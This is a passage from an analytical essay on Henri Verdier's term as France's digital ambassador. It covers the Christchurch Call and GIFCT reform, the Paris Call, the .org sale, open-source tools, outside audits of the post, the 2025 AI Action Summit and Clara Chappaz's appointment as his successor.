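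This is a sensible answer to the objection that a fast removal system could become a tool of censorship, but it has two weak points. The one-hour limit was part of an EU regulation still under negotiation, and the Call itself is voluntary and sets no deadline. The division of roles also relies on everyone knowing what terrorist content is, although Verdier had told the same deputies that states had never agreed on a definition. In practice, much depends on what each country's police choose to report.

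Civil society also joined late. In its account of the negotiation, the ministry names other governments and the companies as France's partners. The advisory network of civil society organisations came after the launch, to help carry out commitments that others had largely settled. It had 44 members by the end of 2020, and the French and New Zealand governments consulted it once a month. Only two of the 44 were French, surprisingly few for an initiative France co-led. The ministry gives no example of the network's advice changing a decision, so it is hard to tell how much the monthly consultations mattered.

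### Reforming the companies' forum

Most of the practical work went through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had founded to coordinate removals. Verdier told deputies that the police flag a piece of content, a platform removes it, and a database then allows filters to recognise copies and stop people from publishing them again. The companies had a useful system before the Call, but they controlled it entirely.

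France pressed for reform of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). Verdier attended its annual forum in San Francisco in July 2019 and a meeting on its restructuring in Seattle in August. By June 2020 GIFCT had a permanent staff, a new director (Nick Rasmussen) and an independent advisory committee that included governments. It also set up working groups that brought together the different supporters of the Christchurch Call.

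Verdier told deputies that the committee was open to five states and five representatives of civil society, but the ministry's 2020 report gives seven states, including France. Seven is the better figure because it comes from a formal report, whereas Verdier was speaking at a hearing. The report describes the committee's meetings as "monthly" in the text but "twice a month" in a table.

The ministry presents the reform as making GIFCT more independent of its founders. This is true of GIFCT's staff, but the four founding companies still formed the board, and the governments only advised. *Techplomacy* could fairly cite this as an example of private ordering, since France had gained a voice in the system but not control of it.

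The reform also produced a crisis protocol, which lets companies coordinate the removal of content during an attack. Verdier took part in workshops on crisis response in Paris in July 2019 and in Wellington that December. GIFCT's members activated their protocol after the attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany, in October 2019, and again after a shooting in Glendale, Arizona, in May 2020. The ministry does not report how quickly companies removed copies of the content in either case, so the two activations do not show how well the protocol worked.

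On 15 October 2020 Verdier told deputies that the record of the Call was entirely positive and that "a balance has been found". The next day an Islamist terrorist murdered the schoolteacher Samuel Paty in Conflans-Sainte-Honorine, near Paris, and posted a photograph of the killing on Twitter. The ministry says the companies' reaction confirmed the progress they had made under the Call but also exposed weaknesses. In the following days Verdier spoke several times to GIFCT's director and its founding companies about how to correct those weaknesses.

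The ministry does not specify the weaknesses. One may have been that the protocol, a procedure for removing images of an attack, did not address the messages that come before it. Paty was killed after a days-long online campaign against him.

France also wanted to know what the companies were doing between crises. From April 2020 an expert group at the OECD worked on transparency reports, in which platforms would account for their removal of terrorist content. The ministry said the aim was to oblige companies to produce these reports, but Verdier described them as voluntary "self-assessment". He thought an annual report from each company was no longer enough and wanted an exchange of data so that others could check the companies' claims. This exchange was probably the most important thing still missing, since without it governments and civil society had to rely on the companies' own accounts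 of their results.

In May 2024 the leaders of France and New Zealand announced a non-governmental foundation to coordinate the Christchurch Call. In July 2025, as Verdier was leaving, Renaissance Numérique still listed the Call among the ambassador's subjects and recommended that his successor keep it. This shows that the Call was still on the French agenda, but not that it had sped up the removal of content since 2020.

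### The Paris Call

The Paris Call sets out nine principles for the security of cyberspace more generally. Verdier inherited it from Martinon, and his task was to promote it and keep its supporters interested. The activity report for 2019 and the figures he gave deputies in October 2020 show almost the same level of support.

| Date | States | Companies | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity report for 2019 | 78 | 634, including professional associations | 343 organisations |
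| October 2020 (Verdier's figures) | 78 | 650 | 350 NGOs |

The first count also listed 29 public or local authorities as supporters of the Call. Verdier told deputies that the Call had become the most important organisation in cybersecurity and illustrated unanimous international agreement that international law applies in cyberspace. But the 78 states supporting it were well under half of the United Nations' members and did not include China or Russia. The United States joined only in 2021.

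Verdier was more convincing about why France wanted companies and NGOs involved. French positions do not always have a majority at the UN, he said, so it helps to show support from outside governments. The Call also opened a discussion of what companies owe their customers, which led to work at the OECD on the private sector's responsibility for security. Verdier told deputies that it was "quite simply criminal" to sell connected devices with the default password "adminadmin", because hackers know that many buyers will never change it, a problem that no treaty between states would fix.

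In January 2020, at a cybersecurity forum in Lille, Verdier launched a consultation of the Call's supporters. More than 100 representatives of companies, governments and civil society contributed. In June, he shared a summary with the supporters and with France's partners at the UN. The ministry called the exercise unprecedented. At most about one supporter in ten can have taken part, which suggests that signing the text was the main commitment for many supporters.

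### The sale of .org

Verdier's favourite example of a state acting well in a multistakeholder body was the fight over .org, the domain that many charities and NGOs use. He told deputies that ICANN had wanted to privatise .org and sell it for $1.5 billion to an investment fund that could not account for the money. He said the fund was also thinking of hiring the former ICANN director behind the plan. The French government alone wanted to stop the sale. It had no formal power to block it, so it argued, asked questions and found allies.

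The ministry's 2020 report wrongly names the Public Interest Registry, the non-profit organisation that runs .org, as the seller in the proposed .org deal. The seller was the Internet Society, which owned the Public Interest Registry and planned to sell it to Ethos Capital for an announced price of $1.135 billion. ICANN did not own the registry, but it could approve or refuse the change of control, and it refused on 30 April 2020.

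Non-profit groups had campaigned against the sale from the start, and Verdier himself said that ICANN's members were almost unanimously against it. The French Ministry of Europe and Foreign Affairs claims that France built a broad coalition, which the European Commission and EU member states then joined. The ministry's English-language *2020 Annual Report Summary* refers only to a "mobilization against the commodification" of the domain, which is a safer description.

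Verdier concluded that a government could defend transparency and ethics as one participant in a debate, without expecting anyone to obey it. France seems to have done so. But in his account, California's attorney general also played a key role by warning that ICANN might owe twenty years of back taxes if it stopped being a non-profit. Because ICANN is a Californian non-profit, the attorney general had legal authority over it. The case is therefore mixed evidence for persuasion, since at least one participant could also have gone to court.

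### Unequal partners

In its 2020 report, the ministry warned that the heavy committee system of multistakeholder governance benefits the largest companies and states, and it named "regulatory capture" as a risk. Small organisations cannot send people to every meeting. Even France had to economise, and Verdier's team prepared its positions for multistakeholder bodies with companies and with Afnic, the association that manages the .fr domain.

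Five years later Renaissance Numérique concluded, more bleakly, that most participants, especially NGOs and civil society, have only marginal influence on the main decisions about digital technology. They work indirectly, by alerting the public or applying moral pressure, while large international companies dominate the bodies that set technical standards. States are also a minority in some of these bodies, so their digital ambassadors have no obvious authority there. Renaissance Numérique was judging the whole system, not measuring influence within the Christchurch Call or ICANN, and the .org campaign shows that civil society can sometimes help to block a decision. But blocking a sale is easier than writing a standard, and the civil society network around the Christchurch Call had only an advisory role.

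Renaissance Numérique also suggested that the ambassador's small team should work more closely with French groups that already attend these meetings, such as Afnic and the Internet Society. These groups could report back and help advance French positions. This would give France more reach, but it would also make it harder to tell whether civil society was acting as a check on governments or helping them.

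### Open tools

Verdier's most distinctive response to this imbalance was to have his team write free software to help civil society hold platforms to account. The work was under way by May 2019, when he published an article for the Open Government Partnership, an international body that promotes transparent government, on strengthening civil society for this role. Marzouki and Calderaro connect the work to his background as a public entrepreneur.

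The team produced four tools against disinformation in 2019:

- a collaborative encyclopaedia of methods, tools and organisations;
- a website where volunteers classified political advertisements on Facebook;
- the detector of automated Twitter accounts;
- a chat system in which people could spot and respond to a campaign as it happened.

In June 2019 Verdier also held a two-day "unconference", a meeting without a fixed programme, for European companies and civil society groups working on disinformation. The ministry says the participants kept meeting afterwards. It also says the tools gave his team credibility with the platforms and privileged access on subjects such as Facebook's ad library. This is plausible, because a diplomat who has tested a company's database can ask better questions about it. The ministry does not say how many people used the tools or how many campaigns they uncovered.

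The program for tracking terms of service, which became Open Terms Archive in 2021, has a clearer record of use. It saves successive versions of online services' terms, so that anyone can see what has changed without asking the company. The team worked with ToS;DR, an association that examines such terms, to recruit volunteers for the program. PEReN, the French government's centre of expertise on digital regulation, used it to follow the terms of Google's and Apple's app stores.

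This tool also depends less on the companies' goodwill than the others did, because services have to show their terms to their users. Twitter could restrict the data that the account detector needed, and Facebook decided what went into its advertising library.

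## Outside assessments of the post, and the test of AI policy

Two outside assessments of the ambassador's post appeared in 2025, the year Verdier left it. The Cour des comptes, the national audit court, examined France's thematic ambassadors as a group. Renaissance Numérique studied only the digital ambassador and discussed his influence at greater length.

### A public face with little weight

Renaissance Numérique published its note in July 2025, as France was preparing to change ambassador. Four staff members and volunteers wrote it, with contributions from the think tank's president, a researcher at Ifri, an adviser at Afnic and the heads of the firms Tech Publica and RS Strategy. They also thanked Bertrand de La Chapelle, who became France's special envoy for the information society in 2006, and Denmark's acting deputy tech ambassador. They compared the French post with its counterparts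 in more than a dozen countries, mainly using ministries' organisation charts and strategy documents. For Verdier's work, they relied heavily on his 2020 hearing and his activity report for that year, so the note covers the later part of his term less well.

The think tank credits Verdier with making French digital diplomacy visible, both at the United Nations and in less formal partnerships. Its most concrete example is the network of European digital ambassadors that France started. The ambassadors meet formally twice a year and talk informally every two months, and a core of six or seven member states coordinates every week. Verdier could not give orders to his own ministry's directorates, but through this network he could enter a negotiation with several governments already on his side.

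At home, too, Verdier worked by persuasion. The think tank Renaissance Numérique calls his method "upward coordination" (*coordination ascendante*). The ministry's directorates knew that whatever he said in public committed France, so they gradually learned to work with him beforehand. It concludes that this strengthened the authority of the post, but it also calls the post "very marginal" in influence and resources, and says the other directorates often only half listened to the ambassador.

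These judgments are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different stages of a decision. Officials had good reason to agree on wording with Verdier, since a public contradiction would have been embarrassing, but less reason to let him choose the policy.

Renaissance Numérique adds that other services sometimes bypassed the ambassador's ideas and prerogatives, and mentions cybersecurity and the fight against information manipulation, but it names no service and describes no incident. The cybersecurity claim fits the early years poorly. The 2020 report of the Ministère de l'Europe et des Affaires étrangères lists eleven negotiating sessions that year in the two UN groups where Verdier led the French delegation, as well as cyber dialogues with the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia.

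The claim is more plausible for information manipulation. In 2021 the government created Viginum, a service that detects foreign digital interference, and placed it under the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security. Viginum has dozens of staff doing the kind of work that Verdier's team began in 2019 with free software and volunteers. Once Viginum existed, other ministries had less need to consult the small team at the Quai d'Orsay.

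The think tank Renaissance Numérique attributes the post's weakness to scarce resources, an unsettled status, a lack of continuity between ambassadors, and barriers between ministries and within the Foreign Ministry. It also cites the role of the Élysée, the president's office, which has led many of France's large conferences on digital subjects since 2017. The think tank welcomes the presidency's interest but says it reduces the ambassador's influence.

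It makes three recommendations:

1. Secure the post and its purpose. The ambassador should stay in the Foreign Ministry, with a broad remit and the existing title. Renaissance Numérique specifically advised against "ambassador for AI and digital affairs", which it feared would reduce the job to AI.
2. Strengthen the post's place in the state. The ambassador should attend every relevant interministerial meeting and have a privileged channel to the Élysée.
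3. Give the post adequate staff and resources, including a fund or programme to support French positions in the bodies that govern digital technology.

The note also proposes an official to follow EU digital negotiations, with links to the French representation in Brussels. The ambassador would remain in the Foreign Ministry for diplomatic legitimacy, but could raise concerns elsewhere without always going through the ministry's channels. That would be awkward in practice, because the directorates that already only half listened to the ambassador would probably not welcome it.

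Renaissance Numérique was arguing for a stronger post, and at least one contributor to its note had a stake in the proposals. Lucien Castex, an adviser at Afnic, helped produce the note, which recommends closer work with Afnic. The note also contradicts itself on an important fact, since one chapter describes the 2018 Paris Call as Martinon's best-known achievement and another credits it to Verdier and the cybersecurity agency ANSSI. Its finding that the post was marginal is still plausible, because the official texts show that the post lacked formal power. But the finding is the judgment of a few well-informed people, and the note does not compare the decisions that the ambassador won with those he lost.

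### The audit court and other critics

The Cour des comptes adopted its final observations on thematic ambassadors on 27 March 2025. The court normally settles such texts after the ministry concerned has replied to its provisional findings. *« Affaire Raffarin »* (Feldman, 2026) reports that the court estimated the ambassadors' total cost at more than €4 million a year and made ten recommendations on how the posts are created, organised and run. With about twenty posts, the average is a little over €200,000 each. Verdier's post probably cost more than that, since he had several policy officers.

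Renaissance Numérique cites the court as saying that work with other ministries and services took up a large share of the digital ambassador's time. It also quotes the court's suggestion that all the thematic ambassadors meet once a year to discuss staffing, budgets and accountability, and that smaller groups meet informally two or three times a year. The court gave three examples of such groups. One would join digital affairs with terrorism and criminal threats, another with the Mediterranean and the Indo-Pacific, and another with science. The auditors evidently thought that digital questions came up in much of the other thematic ambassadors' work. Their proposal for an annual meeting also suggests that the ambassadors did not already hold one.

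Parliament had been fairly positive five years earlier. In the French Senate's *L’essentiel sur… le contrôle budgétaire relatif aux ambassadeurs thématiques*, a summary of the report by Delahaye and Féraud, the senators described the ambassadors' profiles as essentially technical and thought the ambassadors met the needs of French diplomacy "no doubt better than before". The French Foreign Ministry (2020) told the Senate that the function had gradually proved indispensable, in France and in many partner countries. The ministry then had 18 thematic ambassadors and three vacancies. According to Feldman, there were again 18 in February 2026, so the audit had not reduced their number.

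Feldman, who writes for the free-market news site Contrepoints, thinks there should have been one. He calls the posts *fromages*, roughly "cushy jobs", and says they go to sidelined officials, people close to retirement, former presidential advisers, defeated members of parliament and former ministers. Verdier, a technical specialist, does not fit this description well. But Feldman is writing about the whole category, and he does not assess what any ambassador achieved in negotiations. Costs and organisation are much easier to audit than those achievements, because a budget cannot show whether a UN text would have been worse if France's digital ambassador had not taken part.

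### AI before the Paris summit

Artificial intelligence is a more direct test of how far the mandate reached, because within a few years it grew from a small part of the ambassador's work into a subject for heads of state. The 2020 activity report has about three pages on AI and other breakthrough technologies, and eleven on cybersecurity and online content.

The main French initiative of the time was the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). President Emmanuel Macron and Justin Trudeau, then prime minister of Canada, proposed it, and it began in June 2020 with 15 founding members. The OECD hosted its secretariat, while centres in Paris and Montreal supported expert groups on subjects such as data governance and the future of work. GPAI produced studies and pilot projects, not rules. Verdier worked on it, but the political push came from Macron and Trudeau.

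The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, wanted rules closer to law, and in 2019 it set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. CAHAI finished its work in 2021, and a successor committee negotiated a treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. States that join must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they have considerable latitude in how they apply this requirement to private companies.

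The Council of Europe's AI convention is binding, unlike GPAI's work, but it is harder to connect with Verdier. France was one of the Council's 46 members, and the European Commission negotiated on behalf of the EU. As the EU acquired its own AI law, more of the negotiating moved to Brussels. Verdier's mandate included promoting French positions, but on AI France increasingly had to do so through the Commission.

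Renaissance Numérique reports that Verdier also promoted training AI systems in French, as part of a wider effort to make French-language culture easier to find online.

### The summit of February 2025

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, following summits at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom and in Seoul. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* lists three objectives: wide access to independent, safe and reliable AI, a smaller environmental footprint, and global governance of the technology.

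*France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes a move away from an exclusive focus on safety towards adoption. Macron wanted the summit to convey optimism and opportunity, and its main themes included investment, culture, the environment and access for poorer countries. The British had capped their summit at 100 people from 30 countries, but the French decided to "go big". Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy, led the preparations, and Verdier was the envoy for one theme, global governance.

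Verdier's role was real but limited. He co-chaired a working group with Abhishek Singh of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. Their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* reports that the group met for seven months and brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, a total of 52 participants. The AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* gives 70 partners, perhaps because it also counts those consulted less formally. The statement is the better guide to the group's membership because it gives a breakdown and comes from the chairmen.

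The group looked for points of agreement that it could use to map the fields and needs of AI governance. It took a broad view of governance, including technical standards, safety frameworks, ethical guidelines and public policies for particular problems. The method resembled the compass Verdier had drawn for digital diplomacy as a whole. The group also included civil society while the work was under way, which the negotiators of the Christchurch Call had not done.

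A map was useful because governments had already created many forums and sets of principles for AI, and the summit's organisers did not believe that a single initiative could replace them. They wanted to coordinate the existing ones, including GPAI, which was due to meet in an expanded format on 9 February to agree an action plan for the year. Jean-Noël Barrot, the foreign minister, was to take part. A map can help governments see where bodies overlap and where nobody is responsible, but it cannot make those bodies act or settle the harder question of who should have final authority.

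The summit's final declaration was political and equally light on obligations. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories recognise the need for "inclusive multistakeholder dialogues and cooperation on AI governance" and call for a global reflection that includes safety, innovation, sustainable development and international law. Verdier had been using this language for years. Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* reports that the declaration also called for avoiding "market concentration", another of his concerns.

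China, India and the EU supported the declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Agence Europe reports that around a hundred countries backed it, but the list of signatories had about sixty names, and a hundred is closer to the number that attended. Getting China and the EU to endorse the same text was an achievement for French diplomacy. But without the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, the declaration had little influence on the people building the technology. Renaissance Numérique cites the summit as a good example of great powers attending international meetings while pursuing their own strategies, which limits what multilateral commitments can do.

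The think tank also cites the summit as evidence that the Élysée overshadowed the ambassador, whose main task there was to run the working group. The evidence partly supports this. Verdier did not decide the summit's purpose, but he ran the part that best matched his mandate and could bring companies and civil society into it. A thematic ambassador would not normally set the purpose of a meeting of heads of state, so his place in the hierarchy reflects the rank of the subject more than his own standing.

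Verdier's public remarks on AI dealt more with who controls the technology than with the dangers of particular systems. The joint statement includes safety frameworks as one topic among many. His 2026 essay for the Open Government Partnership was about who sets the technology's direction, and by the essay's standard, the statement he had helped to produce a year earlier was at most a beginning.

### Clara Chappaz and the new title

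The government appointed a successor on 10 December 2025, five months after Renaissance Numérique had described the change as imminent. The decree named Clara Chappaz "ambassadrice pour le numérique et l'intelligence artificielle", according to HATVP's *Délibération n° 2025-388* (2025), an opinion from the authority that checks public officials for conflicts of interest. The new title added AI, against the think tank's advice.

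The change of title may not have narrowed the job. Paris Blockchain Week's speaker biography, *Clara Chappaz*, says that she represents France internationally on all digital and AI issues. It says she leads French positions in the G7, the G20, the UN and the OECD, attends technology summits such as the one in India, and coordinates with her foreign counterparts. An event biography is a weak source for an official remit, but these duties are close to Verdier's. She also works from the Foreign Ministry, as Renaissance Numérique had wanted.

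Chappaz has a different background, having headed the government's French Tech mission, which supports start-ups, before becoming secretary of state for AI and digital affairs in September 2024. She then held the same portfolio as a minister delegate until 5 October 2025. She presumably knew the Élysée and the economy ministry far better than a newcomer would, which might help with the marginality the think tank had described. As a former minister, she is also the kind of appointee Feldman objects to.

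In November 2025, a month before the decree, Chappaz had asked HATVP to approve her plan for a one-person consulting firm, ysia. HATVP agreed on 16 December with conditions. The firm may not work for or lobby the departments that served her as minister delegate until October 2028. For three years after leaving the government, she should also consult HATVP before taking on any client in AI or digital technology. These conditions concern her past as a minister. HATVP left her superiors to decide whether she could combine consulting with the ambassador's post. That question matters because a digital ambassador helps negotiate the rules for companies that might want her advice.

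France chaired the G7 in 2026, and a minister again took the lead on AI. In *G7 numérique*, a parliamentary question in the French National Assembly, the deputy Isabelle Rauch congratulated the minister delegate for AI and digital affairs on bringing the G7's digital ministers to the economy ministry. The French programme covered AI safety, the spread of AI through the economy, the protection of minors and the responsibility of large platforms. Ministers usually host other ministers, so this did not slight Chappaz. But all of these subjects had an international side within the ambassador's remit, and as they gained political importance, more senior people spoke for France on them.
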